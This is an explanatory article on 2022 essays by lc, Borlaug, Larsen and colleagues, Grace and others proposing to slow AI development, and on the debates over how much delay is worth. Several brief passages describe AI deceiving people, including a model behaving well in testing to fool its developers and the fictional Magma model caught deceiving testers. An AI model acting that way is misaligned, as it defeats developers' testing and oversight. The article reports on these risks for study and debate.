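# Proposals from within the AI safety community to slow AI development in 2022

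## The 2022 essays and the pessimism behind them

In 2022 several people in the AI safety community proposed slowing AI development. They wrote essays, most of them published on two web forums, for readers who already believed that advanced AI might kill everyone or seize control of the world. They argued that anyone who believed this should at least consider ways to delay such AI. Most of their colleagues thought that slowing AI was impossible or unwise, and few had examined the idea in detail. Katja Grace (2022), who led AI Impacts, a project that researches the future of AI, made the fullest case in December in *Let's think about slowing down AI*.

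### The community and its vocabulary

The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, forum writers, funders and company staff who work on preventing catastrophe from advanced AI. In 2022 it was small. Linch, commenting on Akash's EA Forum post *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* (2022), mentioned an estimate of about 300 alignment researchers and guessed that 30,000 people were trying to make AI more powerful. Many members belonged to the effective altruism (EA) movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good and write on the EA Forum. Others came from LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded. Yudkowsky had also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that was one of the first organisations to work on AI safety.

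A good part of the AI safety community worked at the companies building advanced AI. OpenAI and Google's DeepMind had two of the largest AI safety teams. People worried about AI risk had helped found both companies, and a group of OpenAI's safety researchers had left to start a third, Anthropic. Someone who feared advanced AI might well have friends who were building it, or be building it themselves.

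The essays use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Nobody had built AGI in 2022, and estimates of how long it would take are called timelines.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. This is difficult because developers train modern systems, adjusting them automatically until their outputs score well, rather than writing out their behaviour line by line. A system that scores well in training may still behave quite differently in situations the training did not cover.

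Capabilities research makes AI systems more powerful rather than safer, though the boundary between the two kinds of work is blurry. Grace had often heard that working on capabilities was worthwhile for safety-minded people because it taught them things they would need for alignment and let them push their employers towards safer choices.

### The usual plan

Most of the community hoped to work out how to align AGI before anyone built it, and then to get the leading companies to use the solution. That last step depended on goodwill between the community and the companies, which paid for safety teams and gave them access to the newest models, and few people on either side wanted a quarrel. The plan also included not making matters worse, and Grace described "don't actively speed up AI progress" as a popular position. Newcomers heard much the same advice from everyone. Akash Wasil and his two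 colleagues on the November post, Larsen and Jimenez, recalled that until a few months earlier they had nearly always told technically minded people to work on the core problems of alignment.

In Grace's experience, people in AI safety had "dismissed and ignored" strategies for deliberately slowing AI down. Their first answer was "of course not", and the conversation moved on. She thought her colleagues were inconsistent about what counted as too ambitious. They had spent a decade and a half trying to design a machine that could safely take over the world, and had met each difficulty with enthusiasm, yet they dismissed persuading companies and governments to hold back as hopelessly ambitious.

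She had come across motives as well as arguments against slowing AI. Some people disliked getting in the way of other people's projects. Some found it painful to side with Luddites after all that technology had done for humanity. Some hoped AI would arrive in time to extend their own lives. Others associated "slowing down" with sabotage or terrorism and quickly dropped the idea.

In April, an anonymous LessWrong user, lc, had complained about the silence on slowing AI development, after learning informally that people in the field treated the idea as nearly taboo. Grace agreed that there seemed to have been "a quasi-taboo on the topic". That summer Kerry Vaughan, a former organiser in effective altruism, wrote on Twitter that the companies trying to build AGI were the cause of the safety field's basic problem. Vaughan reported that a number of people in the community agreed but thought it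 should not be said.

"Taboo" is probably too strong a word. Several commenters under lc's essay objected to it, including one who had been discussing the idea with colleagues on and off for five years. lc withdrew the word but still reported a lot of odd resistance. Readers eventually voted the essay up to about 650 points, a very high score for LessWrong and an unlikely one if the community punished any mention of the subject.

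Some of the thinking went on under other names. Grace acknowledged serious work on "differential progress", which means moving effort from riskier kinds of research to safer ones, and on how developers might agree to slow down later, for instance when a dangerous system was ready for release. She saw too little attention to slowing AI now, and under that name. She warned that she had only "a one-person window" into a large community and that things might look different in Washington. Larsen and colleagues similarly admitted that they knew the technical researchers far better than the specialists in AI governance, who study how governments and companies should control AI, and that their ideas might already be common among those specialists.

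Still, other posts from the period fit Grace's description. The user who posted *Slowing down AI progress?* on the EA Forum asked what the movement's consensus was and how much thought had gone into it, having found only one recent blog post. In July, a LessWrong user under the pseudonym Norman Borlaug posted *Slowing down AI progress is an underexplored alignment strategy* (2022). A year later, Borlaug recalled that people at the time "mostly thought slowing down AI was impossible or undesirable", partly for good reasons and partly for reasons that now seemed "pretty dumb".

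### Why the subject opened in 2022

Around this time, more people in the community came to believe that alignment research was failing and that AGI was closer than people had thought.

In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, wrote that the research push it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", according to MIRI's 2024 strategy update. Yudkowsky was much blunter in April 2022, in a LessWrong post known as "Death with Dignity". He posted it for April Fool's Day with a joking title, but the pessimism was sincere. He wrote that humanity would not solve alignment, or even try very hard, and that since survival was out of reach, people should help humanity die with a little more dignity.

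Yudkowsky measured dignity by the log odds of survival, log₂(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability that humanity survives. Any project that doubles the odds adds one bit, so going from a 0.1% chance to a 0.2% chance counts for about as much as going from 50% to 67%. People who thought the situation almost hopeless could therefore still see a point in small improvements. He did not mean this to justify desperate gambles, which he expected to do more harm than good.

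Yudkowsky (2022) gave the reasons two months later in *AGI ruin*, a LessWrong post of 5 June that listed 43 points. Much of the argument about slowing AI assumes some of them. He thought alignment was possible, and wrote that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence, an AI far more able than any human, in six months. As a comparison, he noted that researchers built neural networks for decades with a fragile mathematical function, the sigmoid, in each unit before they found and adopted a much simpler one, max(*x*, 0), that works far better. Alignment may have answers as simple as that, but nobody had them, and Yudkowsky saw no sign that anyone would find them soon enough.

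He thought the lack of second chances made this lethal. Engineers ordinarily learn by failing and trying again, but if an AI is capable enough to kill everyone and its developers have aligned it badly, nobody is left to learn from the mistake. The developers therefore have to succeed on what he called the "first critical try". They can experiment on weaker systems beforehand, but he doubted that the lessons would carry over, because some problems appear only in more capable systems. For example, an AI that understands its own situation could behave well during testing to deceive its developers, and tests on a system too weak to do this would not reveal the problem.

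Eliezer Yudkowsky would have accepted an AI that could carry out some enormous engineering task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but he thought existing techniques were not on course for even that. He was equally pessimistic about the people doing the work, writing that there was "no plan" and that another billion dollars would buy mostly noise.

Many alignment researchers rejected this view. A commenter on *AGI ruin* pointed out that many expected dangerous AI to develop gradually from harmless AI, with early evidence of misalignment and smaller disasters along the way. If they are right, developers get many tries, and the case for despair is much weaker.

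Borlaug cited a forecast from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, which put AGI 13 years away, or about 2035. Larsen and colleagues assumed 5 to 15 years, and that current approaches to alignment would probably not work. One commenter on lc's essay had for years opposed calling for limits on AI, arguing that it would antagonise the industry. The commenter's median estimate had since moved from around 2040 to around 2030, and they now gave "we are running out of time" as a reason to support the idea.

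These beliefs matter for the usual plan, which succeeds only if researchers solve alignment before anyone builds AGI. Suppose the research needs 25 years and AGI is 13 years off. The plan then falls 12 years short, and people can close the gap by speeding up the research, delaying AGI, or both. Someone who has lost hope of speeding up the research can only try to delay AGI. lc reasoned this way in April, arguing that the less hope people had for alignment, the more time they should spend finding ways to slow AI. *The case for Doing Something Else (if Alignment is doomed)*, a related forum post, suggested that MIRI could have kept working on alignment while telling everyone else to "do something else".

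Yudkowsky's pessimism did not lead him to advocate delay in 2022. He thought that if the leading developers all held back, they would only postpone the deadline. But by April 2024 his institute, MIRI (2024), had made public communication and policy its top priority and had grown relatively more hopeful about agreements between governments to halt the most advanced AI development for a very long time.

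People could also favour slowing AI without sharing his near-certainty of doom. Grace had no strong view on whether anyone should try any particular way of slowing AI research, though her first guess was "probably". She wanted people to think before they ruled out slowing AI altogether. She considered herself about as worried as a typical AI researcher, with roughly half of those surveyed more pessimistic than she was. The median respondent saw a 5–10% chance that AI would cause human extinction.

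### The order of events

lc's essay, *What an actually pessimistic containment strategy looks like*, was online by 9 April, within days of "Death with Dignity", and lc knew of no earlier LessWrong post that had raised the subject. Borlaug's followed in July. The best-known reply appeared on 8 August in Astral Codex Ten, the newsletter of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, under the title *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*. Alexander remarked that no question came up more often when he wrote about AI safety. Evidently the idea seemed obvious to many of his readers, however little the specialists discussed it.

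Larsen and colleagues published their post in November. A week later, Orpheus16, Olive Branch and Larsen published a sequel with practical suggestions, *Ways to buy time* (2022). Orpheus16 and Olive Branch are the forum accounts of Wasil and Jimenez. The three writers used "buying time" to mean work whose main benefit is delaying AGI.

Grace's essay of 22 December answered Alexander's objections among many others. She had also replied to him in an interview with Michaël Trazzi. Alexander mentioned the interview in his newsletter but was not sure that the two of them really disagreed. On Twitter she wrote that people had "like eighteen reasons to dismiss this idea out of hand", all of which she disputed. The next day, peterhartree (2022) shared the remark on the EA Forum. Four days after her essay, Barnett (2022), in *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites*, responded to friends who wanted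 to join forces with opponents of AI outside the community. He was "sympathetic to many of the arguments" Grace had made but objected to the choice of allies.

| Date (2022) | Author | Text and place of publication | Thesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| April, by the 9th | lc | *What an actually pessimistic containment strategy looks like*, LessWrong | People who despair of alignment should try to persuade leading AGI researchers to stop. |
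| July | "Norman Borlaug" | *Slowing down AI progress is an underexplored alignment strategy*, LessWrong | Deliberately heavy regulation could gain time for alignment research. |
| 8 August | Scott Alexander | *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, Astral Codex Ten | Turning on the AI companies would mostly hurt the careful ones and help their rivals. |
| 5 November | Larsen and colleagues | *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time*, LessWrong and EA Forum | More alignment researchers should work on making AGI arrive later. |
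| 12 November | Orpheus16 and colleagues | *Ways to buy time*, LessWrong and EA Forum | Outreach, demonstrations of danger and shared safety standards could all gain time. |
| 22 December | Grace | *Let's think about slowing down AI*, AI Impacts, LessWrong and EA Forum | Slowing AI deserves serious thought, and the usual reasons for dismissing it are weak. |
| 26 December | Barnett | *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites*, LessWrong | Delay may be wise, but badly aimed restrictions could make AI less safe. |

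Four of the five proposals in the table were already public when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Grace's essay came out three weeks later, but it was not a reaction to the chatbot. She had been arguing about the subject with people for "many months", and one early reader later remembered seeing a draft around the middle of the year. The public interest in AI that followed ChatGPT may have brought her essay readers that lc and Borlaug had not reached, but the dates don't show how many.

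## What the authors meant by slowing AI down

The people who proposed slowing AI in 2022 all wanted to delay dangerous AI, but they suggested quite different ways to do it. Grace used one term for nearly all of these methods.

### Three senses of slowing

Grace counted three things as slowing down dangerous AI. The first is slower AI progress in general, which might follow from a fall in funding for the whole field. The second is moving effort from riskier work to other work. For example, if many people became worried about very large AI models, researchers and investors might move to other projects, even if total AI research stayed the same. The third is halting a category of work until people have strong reason to think it safe. Researchers might agree that certain systems could cause a catastrophe, and not build them as long as that remained true.

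She deliberately included measures whose supporters want safety and accept slower progress as a side effect, such as a rule that developers must show a system is safe before they build it.

The three senses require different amounts of knowledge. Almost anyone can slow a whole field by making it poorer or more tedious to work in, but to halt only the dangerous work, someone has to identify it. One commenter on the essay saw a dilemma: broad obstruction also affects harmless and useful AI, so more people will oppose it, and with better reason, while precise warnings avoid that problem but show ambitious researchers where the most powerful ideas are. Grace was willing to accept some imprecision because she tentatively expected that even badly aimed efforts would slow AI on balance.

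### lc's containment strategy

lc modelled the proposal on Israel's policy towards Iran's nuclear programme. In lc's account, Israel builds defences against missiles but does not rely on them. It also gets its allies to impose sanctions, sabotages facilities and tries to persuade Iranian scientists to defect. Iran may get the bomb eventually, but every day without it is still a gain for everyone living in Israel. lc thought the AI safety community was putting all its effort into the equivalent of missile defence, namely alignment research, and none into delay.

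Persuasion was the only one of Israel's methods that lc recommended. The essay asked somebody to found an organisation that would try to talk AGI researchers, at DeepMind for instance, out of their work. lc had already tried this on EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that built large language models like OpenAI's and released them to the public. Many of its members knew the arguments about AI risk and agreed with them. lc went into the group's online chat, told members they seemed to be hastening everyone's death, and argued politely with several for about an hour. Some conceded that the group should not have published a particular technical blog post, and some admitted to a perhaps unhealthy interest in publishing exciting work regardless of the danger.

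Soon afterwards the group began trying to use its models for alignment research. It had already hinted at such plans, so this is only weak evidence that the conversation changed anything, and lc did not claim to know whether it had. lc argued that an organisation could handle such conversations much better than one person with an hour to spare. It could talk to the same people repeatedly, test which approaches worked, and help those who left to find other careers.

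lc set some limits to the idea in the comments. Persuasion can delay AGI only while progress depends on insights from a handful of laboratories. If it became common knowledge that anyone with $1 billion to $10 billion could build AGI, lc thought, delaying tactics would probably fail, because DeepMind would have nothing left to publish that made a difference. lc also expected that many researchers whom the organisation convinced would keep their jobs anyway. They could still push their employers towards alignment research, and lc had no wish to see people who were already doing such research resign. In practice, then, a plan to get researchers to stop might mostly have made companies more careful.

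### Borlaug's deliberate overregulation

Borlaug wanted the US Congress to create a committee on "AI bias and public welfare". Companies would need its approval before deploying almost any state-of-the-art model, much as American medical-records systems must comply with privacy law. Academics would have to convince an ethics board that their system would do no harm before publishing. The board would add a new requirement whenever something embarrassing happened.

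To support all this, a publicity campaign would have people harmed by AI testify to lawmakers, commission think tank reports for congressional staff, and use every accident involving ordinary AI to press for more rules. Borlaug expected other governments to copy the United States, having watched them copy one another during the COVID-19 pandemic. The plan also called for effective altruists from China, preferably with high-level contacts in the Communist Party, to work on the same project there.

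Borlaug proposed slowing AI with regulations that Borlaug openly called "stupid". They would be modeled on American zoning rules, which Borlaug blamed for homelessness, and government contracts, which Borlaug blamed for decades of stagnation in spaceflight. The rules would not have to make any AI system safer, because Borlaug wanted only the delay. The public campaign would have focused mostly on bias and unemployment, hiding Borlaug's fear of extinction. Several commenters who were open to slowing AI disliked this deception.

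The plan also had a large gap. The committee would rule on deployment and the ethics boards on academic papers, so a company could have kept training stronger models in private.

A year later Norman Borlaug admitted to writing the essay without much care and in an emotional state, and suggested a better strategy. AI systems would have to pass a set of safety benchmarks, and developers would have to guarantee "a reasonable level of interpretability", meaning that people can understand how a system arrives at its outputs. Eventually, if enough people understood the danger, governments would also set a hard cap on the computing power anyone could use to train a model.

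The cap would fall over time to make up for better algorithms. If researchers halved the computing power needed for a given level of ability every year, regulators would have to halve the cap every year to keep the limit on ability steady. This revised plan would restrict training itself, and it is much closer to Grace's idea of halting work until it is safe than to regulation that people choose because it is bad.

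### Seven ways to buy time

Orpheus16 and colleagues put little weight on governments. They assumed timelines depend largely on the culture of the major AI companies, by which they meant how worried leaders and researchers are, whether they know of concrete steps to take, and how much they would have to give up to take them. They suggested seven kinds of work that might change that culture.

| Kind of work | What people would do | Why it might delay AGI |
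|---|---|---|
| Outreach to AGI researchers | Share written arguments and hold one-to-one conversations | Some researchers have never heard the main arguments, and others have objections that a conversation could answer. |
| New explanations of the risk | Restate theoretical arguments in terms of present-day systems | Many engineers want evidence from experiments before they worry. |
| Demonstrations of alignment failure | Look for deception or power-seeking in real models | A company might hold back a system after seeing it misbehave. |
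| Criticism of alignment proposals | Find flaws in the methods that companies plan to use | Researchers who think an existing method will work might become more cautious. |
| Coordination events | Organise talks, retreats and fellowships | AGI researchers and alignment researchers might come to trust one another. |
| Support for company safety teams | Help these teams or join them | The teams can press their employers to slow research and avoid races. |
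| Company safety standards | Write rules on secrecy, publication and testing | Other companies might adopt the same rules. |

They considered outreach, demonstrations and coordination events the most important. They thought one or two very capable teams could run all the events needed, while five or more teams could usefully work on demonstrations.

Examples of most items already existed. The start-up Encultured was developing a video game in which companies could watch how their AI systems behaved before releasing them. Anthropic had held a retreat on interpretability for researchers from inside and outside the companies. OpenAI had promised in its charter that if another project came close to building AGI, OpenAI would stop competing and help it.

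Many of these activities would have gone on without any talk of buying time. The recommended papers included ordinary alignment research, such as experiments in which AI agents learned the wrong goal in training and competently pursued it in other settings. Orpheus16 and colleagues acknowledged that much of the work had other large benefits. They thought delay was usually the main one but did not argue for that in the post, so a reader could support every activity on the list without agreeing that it should be described as buying time.

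Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, replied that about half the items were excellent, but that the way to do them was to join the companies' safety and governance teams, which were already doing them. He expected the other half to do more harm than good if many people did them badly.

### Who would act on Grace's list

Grace listed 11 measures and noted that different people were best placed to carry out each one. Researchers can carry out several of them. They can decline to advance AI themselves, and those who think their own work might kill everyone can organise and stop together. They can also agree in advance when they would call in outside reviewers, modify an experiment or abandon a line of research. Biologists took a similar step in 1975, when they met at Asilomar in California and agreed on guidelines for recombinant DNA research that prohibited some experiments.

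Another measure would change how scientists publish their research. In the 1940s the physicist Leo Szilárd and others tried to keep nuclear research from helping Germany. Some physicists sent papers to journals to establish that they had made a discovery first, but asked the editors to delay publication indefinitely. Szilárd also proposed showing key papers only to a limited circle and offering funding to scientists who gave up public credit for a time. Grace was not sure whether anyone had paid them.

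She imagined a similar system for AI. A journal would check a result and announce that the paper existed, without giving details. It would also record who had discovered what, release that record later, and pay the scientists who took part. Scientists publish partly to get credit, and this system would let them keep most of it while their rivals learned very little.

Companies could publish less research that helps their competitors, and could agree on when to pause. Funders could move money from building large, poorly understood systems to understanding existing ones, which Grace summed up as "theory before scaling". They could also pay people to stop advancing AI. Grace also allowed for pressure on people who disagreed, including public criticism.

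Governments could limit the supply of computing power by regulating the production and trade of chips. Chip sellers could also refuse some customers, and a wealthy opponent of AI could buy up computing power to keep it from others. Grace gave no figures or dates for these limits.

A later EA Forum post, *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, is much more specific. It proposes a hard cap on the computing power an AI company can use for internal research, with a progressive tax on amounts below the cap. A separate limit on individual training runs would make evasion harder. The aim is to slow the discovery of better algorithms, because companies need computing power to run the necessary experiments. If the worry is mass unemployment, the post instead recommends taxing the use of highly capable systems, since using AI is what displaces workers.

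Grace thought that if the public widely condemned dangerous AI, their disapproval would affect many decisions about which jobs people take, which rules companies adopt and which laws pass. Her suggestions for building this disapproval included demonstrations of risk, science fiction, opinion pieces and television appearances.

### Neighbouring ideas

Differential technological development means trying to change the order in which technologies arrive, so that protective ones come before dangerous ones. Moving researchers from dangerous projects to safer ones does this and also slows AI, and Grace included it on her list. But either effect can occur without the other. Suppose again that alignment needs 25 years of research and AGI is 13 years away. If alignment researchers double their speed, they finish in 12.5 years, just before AGI, without delaying it. If a poorly targeted law instead halves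 the speed of all AI research, including alignment, AGI takes 26 years and alignment takes 50, which is still too late. Delaying AGI to 26 years solves the problem only if alignment research keeps its original pace and finishes a year earlier.

None of the 2022 proposals would have permanently banned AGI. Grace doubted that people would avoid building it forever. She accepted that even a huge effort might delay it by only a couple of years, though she suspected that regulation or public distaste could delay it longer. Some people feared that AI research would never restart once it had stopped, which Grace found so strange that she thought she must be missing part of their reasoning. Her definition of slowing down does allow a permanent end to particular kinds of system if they are inherently unsafe. Borlaug's falling cap on computing power comes closest to a permanent ban, because it has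 no stated end.

Grace's list also includes declining to speed AI up, which was already a popular position but can have very little effect. An engineer who turns down a job at OpenAI delays AGI only to the extent that the next candidate is worse. Grace also wanted people to persuade others to hold back.

None of the proposals included sabotage or violence. lc's comparison with Israel invited misunderstanding, because Israel has used both against Iran, and one commenter pleaded with readers not to harm AI researchers. lc had described the EleutherAI conversation partly to prevent such misunderstanding, by giving critics a real example of "direct action" to discuss rather than an imagined one. Grace usually had in mind more mundane measures than sabotage or a grand worldwide agreement, such as lobbying companies to agree on when they would pause the release of a model.

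### Hard cases

Orpheus16 and colleagues gave an example that tests the definition. In it, a fictional company, Magma, is about to release a model and asks the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that was developing tests for dangerous behaviour, to examine it. The testers find that the model deceives people in some situations. Magma postpones the release and works with the testers to improve the model.

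Magma is slowing AI by Grace's definition, since it has halted something until it is safe. Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI, suggested a narrower definition in a comment on the copy of Grace's essay that peterhartree had shared. He thought slowing AI should mean reducing how fast the world's best or average AI capabilities improve, whether or not anyone deploys them. Magma's model already exists, so postponing its release does not directly slow AI in this sense.

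Another commenter, Seo Sanghyeon, thought that it would do so indirectly, because companies that release less will attract less funding for their next models. Brundage replied that this link had historically been weak, because computing had become cheaper mainly through general progress in chips, demand from video games and less advanced AI products such as speech recognition. Google had also supported DeepMind as a long-term investment without requiring immediate revenue. He added that this might change as the chipmaker Nvidia earned more from data centres. Data centres now bring in most of Nvidia's revenue, so holding back a powerful model probably slows its successors more than it would have in 2022.

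Whether the postponement also delays AGI depends on what Magma does in the meantime. Its next model will arrive later if it moves staff from that model to repairing this one. If it keeps training the next model at full speed, the test will have made one product safer while barely changing when AGI arrives.

Withholding research is another awkward case. Grace included it, and Orpheus16 and colleagues praised Anthropic's commitment not to publish capabilities research that went beyond the state of the art. A company that keeps a discovery to itself slows its rivals but not necessarily itself. By Brundage's definition, it holds back the field's average capabilities but perhaps not its best. Secrets kept purely for profit would delay rivals just as much, though few people would call that an effort to slow AI. Withholding research delays the first AGI only if the leading company depends on what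 others would have built with its results, or if a rival would otherwise have overtaken it.

Brundage thought measures such as restricting computing power, moving researchers into safety work and agreeing on good practices were too different to share a name, and he wrote that many such things were happening already. He agreed with Grace that few people were working on slowing AI in his narrower sense, but thought many of her arguments were really about whether AI policy in general was feasible and worthwhile. Another commenter preferred to talk about preparing for a later slowdown, when extra time would be most useful.

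The criticism is fair. Someone can support safety tests before release and oppose limits on computing power, and an argument for one may not support the other. The breadth of the list is less of a problem for Grace's modest main claim, that people should not dismiss the whole range of measures without further thought. One promising measure would be enough to justify that claim.

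## What extra time would be worth

Grace often heard that slowing AI was futile because everyone would "probably just die a few years later". She thought people were treating any delay short of forever as no delay at all, and called this a bad mental habit. The value of a few extra years depends on what people could do with them and on who dies in the meantime.

### From unsolved alignment to delay

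The argument for delay starts from the fact that nobody knows how to align AGI. People can probably work it out with enough time and effort, but companies may build AGI first. Delaying AGI would therefore give humanity a better chance of surviving it.

In a 2022 Twitter thread, Kerry Vaughan described a race between people trying to build AGI and people trying to make it safe, and concluded that "the actual enemy is time". OpenAI and DeepMind existed to build AGI, so in Vaughan's view every working day at either company slightly lowered humanity's odds. Vaughan argued that even responsible companies that built AGI and then decided not to deploy it would have used up the time. The studies they published, researchers they trained and products they sold would also help other developers follow, so holding back at the last moment would work only if they could stop everyone else too.

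Vaughan admitted to oversimplifying, and the premise that alignment is solvable is less certain than the thread suggests. Borlaug, who quoted the thread with approval, conceded that the problem might have no solution. If it has none, a delay gives people more years to live but never leads to safe AGI, and the argument supports a permanent ban.

Delaying AGI changes the outcome only if researchers solve alignment during the extra time, after AGI would otherwise have arrived. The value of one extra year is the chance that they would find the solution in that year. For someone who thinks the solution is equally likely to come in any of the next 50 years, each year of delay adds 2 percentage points to the chance of solving alignment before AGI. Someone who expects alignment to take centuries should see almost no value in one extra year, even if they are very frightened of AGI.

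Some readers disliked the idea that alignment would be "solved" on a particular day, since developers can always make a system more reliable. They thought an extra year would be certain to reduce the danger a little, rather than having a small chance of removing it.

### The multiplier argument

Larsen and colleagues argued that a year's delay is unusually valuable because every alignment researcher gets the extra year. Akash shared their post on the EA Forum on 5 November 2022. The commenter Emrik called it perhaps the most important thing they had read there, and expressed its argument about delay as a formula.

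Suppose *N* alignment researchers of average ability have *T* years left before AGI. One of them can contribute *T* researcher-years by working until then. If that person instead delays AGI by *d* years, the field gains *N* × *d* researcher-years. The two contributions are equal when *d* = *T*/*N*. With 300 researchers and ten years, that is a thirtieth of a year, so a researcher who could delay AGI by more than about 12 days would add more alignment research that way than by doing it for the whole decade.

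Changing *T* makes little difference. Larsen and colleagues expected AGI in 5 to 15 years, which gives a break-even delay of 6 to 18 days. Growth in the field matters more, because the extra time comes at the end, when there are more researchers to use it. If the 300 researchers grew by 20% a year, there would be about 1,860 after ten years, and a delay of two days would be enough to break even.

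The delay does not have to be certain either. A 1-in-30 chance of postponing AGI by a year is worth the same 12 days on average. But people also have to subtract any chance of making things worse. A project with a 5% chance of delaying AGI by a year and a 3% chance of hastening it by a year gains only about 7 days on average, which is too little.

Some research has to happen in sequence because each step depends on the one before. Only extra time helps with this kind of work. The formula counts total researcher-years, so it treats doubling the number of researchers as equivalent to doubling the time, and therefore undervalues delay.

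On the other hand, Emrik noted that good research also has a multiplier effect. An idea that made 300 people 1% more productive for ten years would add 30 researcher-years, three times what its inventor could contribute as an average researcher in that time. The effects of outreach can spread in a similar way, and Emrik did not know how to weigh the two. Emrik later updated the comment to say they had become much less optimistic about buying time but still thought investigating it was a high priority.

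### Linch's objection

Linch's estimates of about 300 alignment researchers and 30,000 people advancing AI capabilities suggest that it would be very hard for a single person to cause a twelve-day delay.

Suppose all 30,000 contribute equally, and one alignment researcher gives up their own work to offset one of them for ten years. AGI then arrives 10/30,000 of a year later, or about three hours. This gives 300 alignment researchers three more hours each, about a tenth of a researcher-year in total, while the person who switched has given up ten researcher-years. They would need to offset 100 people to break even. The number of years left doesn't change this result, which depends only on the ratio of 30,000 to 300. Linch concluded that someone would have to be about 100 times better at delaying AGI than at alignment research to justify the switch.

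Offsetting 100 people is also harder than persuading 100 people to resign. If a campaigner persuades researchers to resign at a steady rate over ten years, each resignation removes an average of only five years of work within that period. The campaigner would therefore need 200 resignations, one every 18 days, and the employers would have to leave every post empty.

Emrik replied that the number of capabilities researchers should cancel out, because having more of them also makes alignment research less likely to succeed. Linch disagreed, arguing that if alignment researchers found a cheap method that anyone could install like ordinary software, companies would gladly use it and "maybe they'll even thank you". Linch said that asking people not to build AGI threatens their work and sometimes their livelihoods, so it gets harder as more people have a stake in it.

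Max Clarke, another commenter, thought that far fewer people were at the frontier, perhaps 30 in alignment and 3,000 in capabilities. The ratio is still 100 to 1, so the case for the average frontier alignment researcher to switch to slowing AI is no stronger. But Clarke argued that the other 270 alignment researchers would give up little by switching. Each would have about 11 capabilities researchers to influence. If together they got a tenth of the 3,000 to stop, ten years of work would take the rest about 11, assuming nobody replaced those who left, which Clarke called a very big "if".

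Linch's calculation is sound for persuading people one at a time, and it counts heavily against lc's plan to talk researchers out of their jobs. It applies much less to measures that affect thousands of people at once. Larsen and colleagues hoped that if a convincing test showed a new model to be dangerous, several companies might slow down and delay AGI by years. A six-month delay across the whole field would give 300 alignment researchers 150 researcher-years, as much as 15 people working for a decade. Emrik similarly noted that each argument or rule can reach more people when there are more AGI researchers. The multiplier argument therefore supports a few ambitious projects with a real chance of changing what whole companies do, but gives most individuals little reason to take up persuasion.

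### How many researchers should switch

Larsen and colleagues recommended that 40–60% of alignment researchers work on buying time, up from about 20% by their estimate. In a field of 300, the number would rise from 60 to between 120 and 180. They also wanted 20–40% of community-builders, who recruit and support new people, to work on it, up from about 10%.

In a rough calculation by Larsen and colleagues, each hour an alignment researcher spent on buying time yielded 1.5 to 5 quality-adjusted hours of research by others. If 300 people share the gain equally, each hour of effort delays AGI by 18 seconds to a minute. Larsen and colleagues called some of their assumptions conservative but were still revising the figures, so the calculation is weak support for moving a large part of the field to this work.

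Their recommendation also relied on the belief that alignment research is more heavy-tailed than buying time, meaning that a few exceptional people do a larger share of the valuable work. They thought a typical participant in SERI MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers, could run useful experiments or explain the risks to engineers, but would probably not produce a major new idea.

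If 10 of the 300 researchers do half of all the useful work, each of the ten would have to delay AGI by six months to make up for leaving, while each of the other 290 would have to delay it by only about six days. Larsen and colleagues therefore wanted people with promising research plans to continue, and were most eager to move those who had tried for years without finding one. They conceded that it was extremely hard to tell which of the best tenth of junior researchers would turn out to be exceptional.

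Emrik doubted the claim, since a few people also have most of the social influence. But Emrik still thought that top researchers should usually stay where they were, because the people best at influencing others are mostly not the best alignment researchers. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, suspected that anyone the post could persuade to leave technical work was probably a poor fit for ambitious work on strategy. Others, including Oliver Habryka of LessWrong, feared that it would do harm if many people moved into this work.

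The estimate of 20% is doubtful too. Spencer Becker-Kahn wrote that he had more or less always regarded safety work on near-term systems as a way of buying time. If such work counts as buying time, many people were already doing so in their existing jobs.

### What else changes in a year

Grace saw value in a year's delay beyond the extra researcher-hours, because politics, public opinion and the evidence about AI all change. A government that ignores the danger may lose office, and experiments may show whether the theoretical worries apply to real systems. Grace thought most people had never heard the arguments that might persuade them to agree with the AI safety community. She guessed, for example, that many assumed programmers wrote modern AI systems by hand, and might worry more if they learned that even the makers do not understand how the systems work.

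In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, researchers at Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI, consider where effort does the most good. They accept that work aimed at an early AGI is more neglected and that the risk of an AI takeover is higher if AGI comes soon. But a later AGI gives people more time to prepare and to build up resources before the critical period. This supports delay for a different reason from the multiplier argument: people can use the first extra years to get better at using the later ones.

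Waiting can also be dangerous if existing AI systems could already cause a catastrophe. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a single laboratory's choice of whether to pause. During a pause, the laboratory adds no danger from new capabilities, but the danger from what it has already built continues. A month's delay is worthwhile if the research done in that month removes more future danger than the month of waiting adds. Suppose a month of research would reduce the remaining risk from 20% to 19.8%. The laboratory should wait only if its existing systems have less than a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe that month. The simplest version of the model assumes that the laboratory later resumes the path it would have followed without the pause, which is false if it has gained computing power in the meantime.

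### The cost to people alive now

People who hope that AI will cure diseases or reverse ageing have a reason to want it soon. Grace acknowledged that a short delay would be fine for later generations but that "our own generation" might die just before reaching a utopia. She did not try to weigh this loss against the danger.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who had spent much of his career arguing for the importance of preventing human extinction, made the calculation about three years later. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) took a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. About 170,000 people die every day, so a world without superintelligence is not safe for people alive now. Bostrom compared building it to having risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

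His simplest model is a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it still increases life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which allows a risk of up to 97%. This limit depends heavily on the assumed benefit. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

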